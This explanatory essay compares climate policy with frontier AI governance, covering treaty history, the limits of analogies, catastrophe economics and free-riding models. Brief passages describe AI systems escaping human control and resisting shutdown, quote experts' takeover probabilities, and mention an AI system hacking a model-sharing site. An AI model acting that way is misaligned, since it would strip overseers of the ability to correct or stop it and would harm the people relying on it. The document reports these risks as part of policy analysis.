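# Climate change mitigation as a model for governing AI risk

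## Climate policy and AI governance: the background

Climate change mitigation is the effort to limit global warming by cutting the emissions that cause it. Governments have worked on it together since the late 1980s, making it one of the longest attempts to manage a global danger created by profitable technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, company rules and international bodies meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and most of it dates from 2023 or later. Because climate change and AI risk both cross borders and come from things people want to buy, many writers have looked to climate policy for guidance on AI, though others think the comparison is misleading.

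### How greenhouse gases build up

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat in the atmosphere. Methane, nitrous oxide and some industrial gases also trap heat. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Overview of Greenhouse Gases*, these gases stay in the air for a few years to thousands of years. They therefore have time to mix thoroughly, and their concentration is roughly the same all over the world, whoever emitted them. A tonne of CO2 from a power station in Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne from Dhaka. No country can protect its own climate by cutting only its own emissions, and every country gains from cuts that others make.

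The warming caused by CO2 depends more on the total emitted than on the yearly rate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, finds a nearly linear relation between warming and all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which on the central estimate caused about 1.1°C of warming. Halving emissions would therefore only halve the rate of warming. The temperature stops rising only when net CO2 emissions reach zero, meaning that people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit.

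The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) shows how little one year of lower fossil emissions changes. It projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict cut oil use. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, are still projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The concentration of CO2 in the air is on course to reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level. People can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, less than four years' worth at the present rate.

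### The climate agreements, 1988 to 2026

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of the science, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The panel published its first assessment in 1990. The United Nations' *Climate negotiations timeline* (2018) records that the panel and a world climate conference called for a treaty that same year, and that negotiations began.

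Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the next month. Its stated aim is to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. The US was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and every nation eventually signed, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The convention's members have met almost every year since 1995 at a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

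The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. It set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries, and global emissions kept growing. The protocol took legal force in 2005, after Russia ratified it, according to Penn State's *History of the UNFCCC and Kyoto Protocol*.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol. They voted only to "take note of" a non-binding political statement, as the World Economic Forum's *From 1800 to COP26* (2021) records. This looked like failure at the time, but the statement turned out to be something of a first draft for later agreements. A year later, in Cancún, governments wrote its main elements into formal UN decisions. *History of UN Climate Talks*, from the US think tank C2ES, describes the 2015 Paris Agreement as a hybrid that kept part of Kyoto's top-down approach.

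Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it came into force less than a year later. Its goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own climate plan and, according to the United Nations' *The Paris Agreement*, should submit a new one every five years.

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, under the notice in *Paris Agreement, United States of America* (United Nations, 2025). It will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice (United Nations, 2026). The country is the second-largest emitter today and the largest in history. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes American governors and members of Congress promising at the latest conference that their country would return.

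That conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without a cover decision, the overall political text that countries normally agree at the close. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) notes that this had not happened since 2009. It reports that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and that more than 130 parties refused a text that left them out. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) instead attributes the collapse mainly to the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text called for a move away from fossil fuels. It reports that many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its flaws. Neither account is disinterested, since the European Parliament is an EU institution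 and Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Both accounts show that a determined minority can block a decision, because the conference works by consensus.

Delegates adopted decisions on adaptation and on support for workers and regions hurt by the decline of fossil fuels, though Chatterjee and Kung call the results weak. Delegates could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

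Thirty-four years after Rio, governments broadly agree on the science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they still argue over who is most responsible, how to track targets and whether to compensate the countries that suffer most. UNEP estimates that present commitments put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026) and considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). But the Global Carbon Project finds that total CO2 emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. It is hard to tell how much of that slowdown is due to the treaties and how much to cheaper technology.

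### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Their systems write text and computer code and answer questions. Increasingly they also work as agents, where a user sets a goal and the system carries out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

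A company trains a large AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips, and running the finished model takes additional compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so lawmakers use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. Compute is also easier to find than most other inputs to AI, because Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The data centres' electricity use and the resulting emissions are a separate matter for energy policy.

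The risks people associate with AI fall roughly into four groups. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, or someone with little training uses one to work towards a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended harm, as when a system makes a mistake or carries out an instruction in a way its user didn't want. Loss of human control would be worse, because AI systems would pursue goals of their own and their operators could no longer correct them or switch them off. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, while others consider that far-fetched. Social disruption can happen even when nobody intends harm and the systems work properly. It includes rapid job losses, a flood of convincing fakes, and a concentration of power among the systems' owners.

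### The rules for AI in late 2026

AI companies wrote the earliest rules themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with their own safety frameworks. These documents mostly rely on thresholds. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests and can rewrite the document.

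Binding law came first in Europe, where the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

In the United States, states have moved ahead of the federal government in regulating frontier AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any by early December 2026.

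International arrangements are less developed. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have produced declarations and voluntary commitments, including a promise by sixteen companies at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This resembles climate policy around 1990, when there was a new scientific panel and a series of conferences but no convention. The comparison is loose, since the EU already has binding law for AI, whereas its carbon market opened only in 2005, thirteen years after the Rio summit.

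### Four terms

*Mitigation* reduces a danger at its source, for example by closing a coal plant or limiting the development of dangerous AI. *Adaptation* reduces the harm a danger does once it is present, for example by building a sea wall against floods or strengthening cybersecurity against attackers who use AI. Climate policy needs both because some warming has already happened. AI policy probably does too, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

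An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Car exhaust, for example, contributes to warming that affects people other than the driver. If a company sells a model that makes fraud easier, the fraud victims bear a cost that does not appear in the company's accounts. A *public good* is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. A stable climate is the usual example. In AI, a published technique for keeping models under human control would be a public good, because rival companies could use it for free and the whole public would be safer.

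Economists expect markets to supply too much of an activity that harms outsiders and too little of a public good. This is the standard case for government action on both climate change and AI, but it applies to AI only in part. A chatbot that insults customers or deletes their files loses its maker money, so companies have their own reasons to fix such faults. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

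### The question

Second Thoughts' 2023 blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* was an early attempt to identify which parts of the climate record, good or bad, show what would work for AI. It drew an encouraging lesson. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay appeared, the oil and car industries opposed serious action, and hardly anyone could picture a solution. Decades of work by scientists, inventors and campaigners changed that. The essay recommended the same long-term approach for AI, which meant building organisations, earning officials' trust, gradually shifting public opinion and winning small victories early.

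The essay also described how AI risk differs from climate change. Anyone with the right instruments can measure warming, but AI risk has no agreed unit. Clean energy can now be cheaper than fossil fuels, whereas safe AI may never be cheaper than unsafe AI. Other differences make AI risk easier to address. Safety measures should cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy supply, and many people who build AI admit the danger, which few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

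Second Thoughts argued in 2023 that efforts against climate change were starting to succeed. Technological progress has since supported that view more than diplomacy has, given the American withdrawal and the collapse at Antalya. The advice to be patient is also harder to apply to AI because of timing. At present emissions and the IPCC's central estimate, CO2 adds about 0.02°C of warming a year, so slow institutions have time to do some good. AI capabilities can change a great deal in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

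## What it takes for a lesson from climate to apply to AI

Patience suited climate policy because warming is slow. The same advice could fail for AI even if everything Second Thoughts wrote about the climate movement is correct. Any lesson from climate depends on conditions like this one, and people seldom state them. Writing the lesson out as a four-step argument makes them visible:

1. In climate policy, measure M led to result R.
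2. It did so because conditions C held.
3. Conditions C also hold for AI.
4. So M would lead to R for AI.

This problem also arises in social policy, where programmes that worked in one place have failed in another. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2013) argues that a policy's success in one place is evidence that it will work in another only if it can play the same causal role in both places and everything else it needs to work is present in the new one.

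### How the argument can fail

Sometimes the climate policy being copied did not cause the result credited to it. CO2 emissions have grown more slowly over the past decade, but if cheap solar panels caused most of the slowdown, an AI treaty modelled on the climate treaties would copy something that achieved little. *AI is moving fast* (Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson, Route Fifty, 2025) recommends climate governance as a model for AI rules that can adapt to unexpected uses such as deepfake pornography. It concedes that climate governance has yet to show it can meaningfully reduce emissions, but credits it with keeping the world's attention on climate risk and providing a forum to debate who should do what. Those are real achievements, but a government that copies climate governance on this evidence should expect attention and debate, and perhaps no safer technology.

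M may also have caused R, but for a different reason than people think. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers in poor families food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Nutrition improved there, but the same programme achieved nothing in Bangladesh. The programme needed to reach whoever decided which family members got the food. In Tamil Nadu that was the mother, but in Bangladesh it was the mother-in-law, whom the programme had not taught.

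Why a measure works also affects how it should be designed. Hardie and Cartwright point out that cameras in car parks should be visible if they work by deterring thieves, but hidden if they work by helping police catch thieves in the act. Similarly, AI companies' safety reports must be public if they work by embarrassing careless companies, but can be confidential and contain far more detail if they work by informing regulators.

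In other cases it is clear why a measure worked, but the new setting lacks what the measure needs. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee. California then cut class sizes quickly and on a large scale, but the policy failed there. Schools had to hire less experienced teachers and take over rooms from other activities that had helped pupils. A law that puts expert inspectors in every AI company would have the same problem if there were too few experts.

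Even if a lesson from climate policy applies to AI, partial success may be worth less. Halving CO2 emissions halves the rate of warming, so partial success in climate policy is worth having. Second Thoughts argues that most AI harms, such as spam and automated crime, also grow gradually with capability. The exception is the point at which AI systems could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is. If it exists, a measure that halves the number of dangerous systems might only postpone disaster.

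### Metaphors and warnings

To be a lesson rather than a metaphor, a comparison with climate must include a measure, its result and the conditions behind it. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, observes that both debates feature "doomers", a feared point of no return and companies that put profit before the public. These likenesses, even if they are real, don't give a government a measure to copy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow from climate policy and public health because AI also has feedback loops and tail risks (unlikely but extreme outcomes). Those could be the conditions in step 2, but one still has to find a measure that worked because of them.

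Metaphors still influence policy. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended law-and-order responses, but the majority was smaller among those who read "virus", who gave more weight to measures like those in public health. Proposals for new AI institutions can have a similar effect. A call for an "IPCC for AI" suggests that AI governance mainly lacks agreed science, while a call for an "IAEA for AI", after the UN's nuclear agency, suggests that it mainly lacks inspectors.

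A warning has the same form as a lesson, but with a bad result. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a longtime climate campaigner, gives an example. The target of 1.5°C helped advocates hold governments to account, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, which the science never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The essay warns AI safety advocates against a similar fixation on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The warning depends on harm rising gradually, which is a fair description of the harm from fraud and job loss, but perhaps not from losing control of AI.

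### How the two problems differ

Step 3 requires comparing climate change and AI on the features that make policies work. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a forum post that compares AI with seven things, including aliens and nuclear fission, lists several of the differences below. Second Thoughts and the climate campaigner add others.

| | Climate change | Frontier AI | Effect on governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
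| Number of actors | Billions of emitters, in every country | A handful of leading companies, in very few countries | Easier, while it lasts |
| Private benefit of the harmful activity | Large, but cleaner sources can supply much of the same energy | Large, and often from the same abilities that create the danger | Harder |
| Measurability | Instruments measure CO2 and temperature in agreed units | Tests measure some abilities, but risk has no unit | Harder |
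| Delay before harm | Decades or centuries for the worst harm | Some harm already, and possibly years for the worst | Harder |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries, but societies can respond as it unfolds | A company can withdraw a model it runs itself, but not published weights; extinction is permanent | Harder in the worst cases |
| Scientific agreement | Strong on the cause | Weak on the size of the worst risks | Harder |
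| Substitutes | Solar, wind and batteries, often cheaper than fossil fuels | No safer system that is clearly as useful | Harder |
| Speed of change | About 0.02°C of warming a year | Large gains in capability within a year | Harder |

The main advantage AI regulators have over climate regulators is the small number of developers. A regulator can list the frontier companies and send people to each of them, which no climate ministry could do with drivers and farmers. But the number of developers could grow, since the next companies are only months behind the leaders. Second Thoughts adds that delay usually makes AI safer, though it means losing some benefits. In climate policy, by contrast, red tape now mostly holds up wind farms, power lines and other green projects.

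The benefits of AI make restraint much harder to argue for than cuts in carbon emissions. AI may speed up medical research, for example. Its benefits can also be hard to separate from its harms. People who buy electricity from a coal plant have no use for the CO2, so engineers can remove it without changing the product. But an AI's ability to find flaws in software helps both criminals and the people who fix the flaws, so removing that ability would also remove the benefit.

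There is also less agreement about how dangerous AI is than about how dangerous climate change is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that the threat to humanity's existence is less pressing than alarmists think, but it urges preparation as AI approaches human-level intelligence. Because of these gaps in measurement and substitutes, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt emphasizes measuring AI risk and making safety cheaper.

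Speed may matter more than anything else in the table. act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that most global problems get easier to solve cooperatively over time. When overfishing eventually depletes fish stocks, for example, the fishing nations see that they would all do better with limits. With AGI, act65 argues, this learning would come too late or not at all. That claim seems too strong for misuse and accidents, which already cause visible damage. The climate campaigner mentions an incident this year in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many people took it as a warning shot. The argument is more convincing for loss of control, where the first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it.

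### What writers have taken from climate policy

Some of the most practical proposals come from Raimi, an energy researcher, in a 2026 essay for *Resources*. Raimi wants governments to act against catastrophic AI risk even if it is unlikely, and to plan for job losses before they happen. Raimi also wants data centre developers to consult residents and offer them real benefits, since local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of projects in the United States. Finally, Raimi proposes that the federal government put part of any enormous AI profits into a permanent public fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil money.

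The four steps help test the idea of a fund. Norway can tax oil companies heavily because the oil lies under Norwegian waters, and a company that wants it has to accept the terms. An AI company can move its profits, and to some extent its data centres, to another country, so the condition that made oil funds possible only partly holds for AI. Raimi's suggestions include a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process. Companies would find this tax harder to avoid if governments collected it where the customers live.

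Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, argues that AI governance is ignoring what climate policy has learned about precaution and about early choices that become hard to undo. Schwab summarised the argument in *What AI governance can learn from climate* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader who works on climate thought most of the parallels were true but saw few actions to take from them. To this reader, the parallels were mainly evidence that fast-moving problems with deep uncertainty and many parties are hard to handle wisely.

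Schwab replied that governments should require models to pass legally binding capability tests before release, that treaties should make leaving costly, and that campaigners should use the access to parliaments that climate groups and others have already won. The first two proposals come from a different environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its quick success is encouraging. Schwab notes in *Governing the unprecedented* that governments negotiated it within two years. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes that success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and money and technology for developing countries. AI policy lacks the consensus and the alternatives, though governments could supply the money whenever they chose.

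Legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate change policy for lessons about the existential risk that AGI might pose. The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, uses the comparison to criticize the weak response to AI risk. It argues that after forty years the world has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, but little more than a few underfunded safety institutes to address loss of control over AI. This is a fair comparison of effort, but it doesn't show whether the same institutions would work for AI.

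*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, mostly offers warnings. It says the climate movement fixated on a threshold, neglected adaptation, relied too much on facts and fear, and expected a crisis to bring change by itself. It adds that the movement dismissed China as a wrecker. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The paper also admits that the comparison fails in some respects, because AI has few developers, large benefits and no scientific consensus.

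Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that international AI governance already looks a good deal like climate governance. Schiff compares it with climate, aviation, organic food and open-source software, and finds climate the closest match because countries agree on broad goals and then do largely as they please, with little enforcement. The comparison describes how AI is governed now, and it is hardly flattering. Schiff adds that AI may have the least to learn from precedent because it changes so quickly.

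### Doubts about analogies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not climate change. Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous AI requires substantial resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, rules like those for nuclear technology may work. If anyone can build it cheaply, genetic engineering is a better guide.

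Genetic engineering is another field where a measure, in this case a research pause, worked at first and failed once conditions changed. In the 1970s biologists worldwide paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and resumed under agreed restrictions. Their community was small and broadly agreed on the risks, and the questions were mostly technical. When scientists later called for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos, more people and money were involved, and nobody could settle the ethical disputes. A Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments, but AI researchers had no consensus on the risks, and even many of the letter's signatories ignored the call.

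Vermeer repeats another scholar's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", but still thinks policymakers should use history. *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, warns that analogies can narrow people's imaginations, because AI is itself a tool for governing. Inspectors might use AI to read millions of records or to test other AI systems. Regulators could not use coal in this way. This could make AI easier to govern than any precedent suggests, provided inspectors can trust the systems they use.

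### A small chance of catastrophe

Raimi's case for acting on unlikely dangers comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that even a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify strong action. Weitzman's argument depends on fat tails, meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the mathematics of what Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's level equal to 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poor, and a standard formula puts its value at $C^{-\eta}$, where a larger η means that the value rises faster as people get poorer. The amount of consumption worth giving up today for one certain extra unit in the future is then

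$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here y is the natural logarithm of C, f(y) is its probability density, and β reduces the value of things that come later.

If η is 2 and consumption fell to 1% of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 10,000 times as much as it is now, and every further tenfold fall would multiply that value by 100. Under a bell curve, the probability eventually shrinks faster than the value grows, so the total is finite. But people have limited data on extreme climates and have to estimate the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Weitzman showed that this extra uncertainty can leave a tail that shrinks only as a power of y. With a fourth-power tail, the total has no limit. Going from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption, for example, cuts the probability density only about fivefold, while the value rises a hundredfold.

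To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which he labelled D for "death". The result depends heavily on where that floor is, and economists can estimate it only roughly from the value people place on avoiding their own death. The theorem supports strong action on climate change but does not give a figure for how much.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and decides whether to accept AI that would transform the economy but might cause extinction. If the risk comes all at once, when AI takes over, the planner accepts the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. Even at about 1%, which the paper takes as the low end of AI experts' estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, and almost all consumption under some assumptions about how people value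 it.

An obvious objection is that the AI probabilities are matters of judgement, while the risk of extreme warming depends largely on a physical quantity. That quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of CO2. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* finds that warming could threaten civilisation within two or three centuries if sensitivity is at the high end of the IPCC's range and the climate passes various tipping points. Scientists can narrow that range with temperature records and evidence from past climates, but AI risk has no such quantity to measure. Dahlgren reports that the AI safety researchers Jonas Vollmer and Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and 40% respectively, though Vollmer's figure also includes the death of humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remains unregulated. The three were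 answering somewhat different questions, but there is no record of past takeovers to show whose estimate is closest.

This objection undermines any exact figure, including the 10%. It is a much weaker reason to think the risk is negligible, because Weitzman's result comes from not knowing the probabilities well. Someone who wants to ignore the danger on the planner's reasoning has to be confident that its probability is below about one in 350. But the same reasoning could justify huge spending to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe, so there has to be some independent evidence that the danger is real.

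Weitzman's argument also falls short of the four-step form because it gives a reason to act but doesn't include a measure M that produced a result R. A government that accepted the argument would still have to choose between licensing, safety research and a halt to training. The argument has also not been enough to persuade Congress to adopt a federal carbon price, which Raimi lists among the good policies that Congress has never passed.

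### Adaptation

For years climate campaigners avoided talking about adaptation because it sounded like giving up. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes Al Gore, who in 1992 called faith in adaptation "ultimately a kind of laziness". Gore had changed his mind by 2008, but flood defences and other protection arrived late in many of the places that needed them most, and are still underfunded. *Notes* suggests that AI safety advocates may be making the same mistake by concentrating on technical research and rules for developers.

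Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, make a similar case in a passage the campaigner quotes. Most existing plans try to control which AI systems companies build and how those systems spread. This gets harder as more developers can build advanced AI, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The researchers therefore want society to reduce the harm AI does once it is in use, in addition to trying to prevent it.

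The climate record gives only moderate support for this. It is well established that adaptation came late, but it is harder to know whether campaigners were wrong to fear that it would weaken support for emissions cuts. The conditions also differ from one AI harm to another. Adaptation works best when damage comes in a series of separate events, so that people can learn from one and prepare for the next. Fraud and attacks on computer networks follow this pattern. Banks can add checks before large transfers, and hospitals can keep backups and practise working without their computers. These defences have to be ready sooner than a sea wall, because an ability that only the leading companies' models have today may appear in freely available models within months.

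People cannot adapt to extinction, and they could do little about AI systems they could no longer switch off. Preparation might still help, for example by keeping power grids and weapons out of reach of a system that misbehaves. There will be time to build defences if companies and governments take years to put each new generation of AI to use, but if AI systems improve themselves within months, most of the protection has to come from prevention. A country gets most of the benefit of strengthening its own hospitals, whatever its neighbours do, but it cannot prevent an uncontrollable AI system on its own if another country is willing to build one.

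## Free riding and racing: why agreements are hard to keep

Free riding, or enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, makes it hard for countries to agree on restraint. Once other countries have cut their emissions, a country that keeps burning coal gets the same stable climate and saves the expense. A national government can deal with free riders by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to tax countries. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, so that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

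### How much a self-enforcing treaty can achieve

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than no treaty would. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, explain why, using a simple version of the model from Barrett's later work.

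Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. One country's cut is worth 1 to each of the ten and costs the country making it c. If c is between 1 and 10, no country cuts alone, because it would pay c and get back only 1, but all ten would gain if everyone cut. Now suppose each country first decides whether to join a treaty, and the members then decide together, cutting only if the group benefits. With n members, each member's cut is worth n to the group, so the members cut when n is at least c.

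If c = 4.5, each of five members gets 5 from the five cuts and pays 4.5, a gain of 0.5. If one left, each remaining cut would be worth only 4 in total to the other four, so they would stop cutting and the country that left would lose its 0.5. No member therefore has a reason to leave. An outsider gets 5 without paying. If it joined, it would get 6 and pay 4.5, leaving 1.5, so it stays out. The treaty settles at five members, the smallest group for which cutting is worthwhile. For any c, that number is c rounded up.

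| Cost of a cut (c) | Members | Gain if all ten cut | Gain from the treaty | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 55 | 27.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 | 20% |

Treaties fall furthest short of what is possible where cooperation is worth most. In a group of ten countries, if emissions cuts are expensive, the treaty needs all ten and collapses if one leaves. If cuts are cheap, two members are enough to sustain the treaty, so the other eight can stay out knowing it will continue.

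The model assumes that countries are identical, decide once whether to join, cut by a fixed amount or not at all, and can neither pay nor punish each other. If countries can instead choose how much to cut, the model often predicts even less cooperation. Karp and Simon prove that a stable treaty then has at most three members, provided that benefits grow in proportion to total cuts and that the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or accelerating pace. But they also show that the second condition can easily fail, since a new technology can make some of the deeper cuts cheap. A stable treaty can then be of any size and capture up to the whole gain from cooperation. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that treaties can also be much larger once the model includes trade in goods and fuel. The limit of two or three members therefore depends on particular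 equations, while the temptation to stay out arises much more generally.

The small number of frontier AI companies also helps. With three parties instead of ten, a two-member agreement at c = 1.5 would capture two-thirds of the possible gain.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is the best-known attempt to bind countries to emissions cuts. It committed 37 industrialised countries and the European Community to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It left out China, India and other developing countries because rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to act.

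In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

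Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 6% below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Under the protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30% of it, in the next period. Canada escaped this penalty because, having withdrawn, it had no target in the next period.

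Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that Kyoto's limits were too generous but that tighter ones alone would not have helped. A treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and Kyoto enforced neither. Trade restrictions are one possible means of enforcement, though Barrett doubts that strong ones would be credible or seem legitimate.

Economists disagree about how much Kyoto reduced emissions. In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that it lowered domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries with targets. They found no reduction in the emissions from what those countries consumed, because the countries imported more carbon-intensive goods. In 2017, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared major emitters that had targets with weighted combinations of countries that had none, and found very little evidence of any effect.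 The collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 recession also cut emissions, so the treaty's effect is hard to isolate.

The American and Canadian decisions look like free riding but only partly fit Barrett's model. In the model, a member stays because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. The European Union carried on without the United States, and again after Canada withdrew. This was better for the climate than giving up, but it meant that countries could leave without penalty. The Senate vote also had a domestic explanation, since many senators worried about the cost to American industry regardless of what other countries did.

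### Experiments with a danger threshold

Countries might cooperate more readily if they knew that failure would bring disaster. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with a game, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats. Six players start with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

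When the risk of loss is 90%, cooperation is clearly worthwhile. A player who pays €2 in every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €4 on average. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that people gave more when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst outcome, because they had paid and still faced the loss. When the risk is 10%, a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average, so not cooperating was reasonable.

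In these games the players knew the target. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), argued that a known threshold can turn climate negotiations from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how economists usually treat these negotiations, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. But if everyone knows the threshold and the group can only just reach it, every contribution is essential, so each party does better by contributing as long as the others do. In their experiments, fear of a known threshold made success almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad the damage would be. In the theory set out in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), uncertainty about the threshold itself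 normally makes cooperation collapse.

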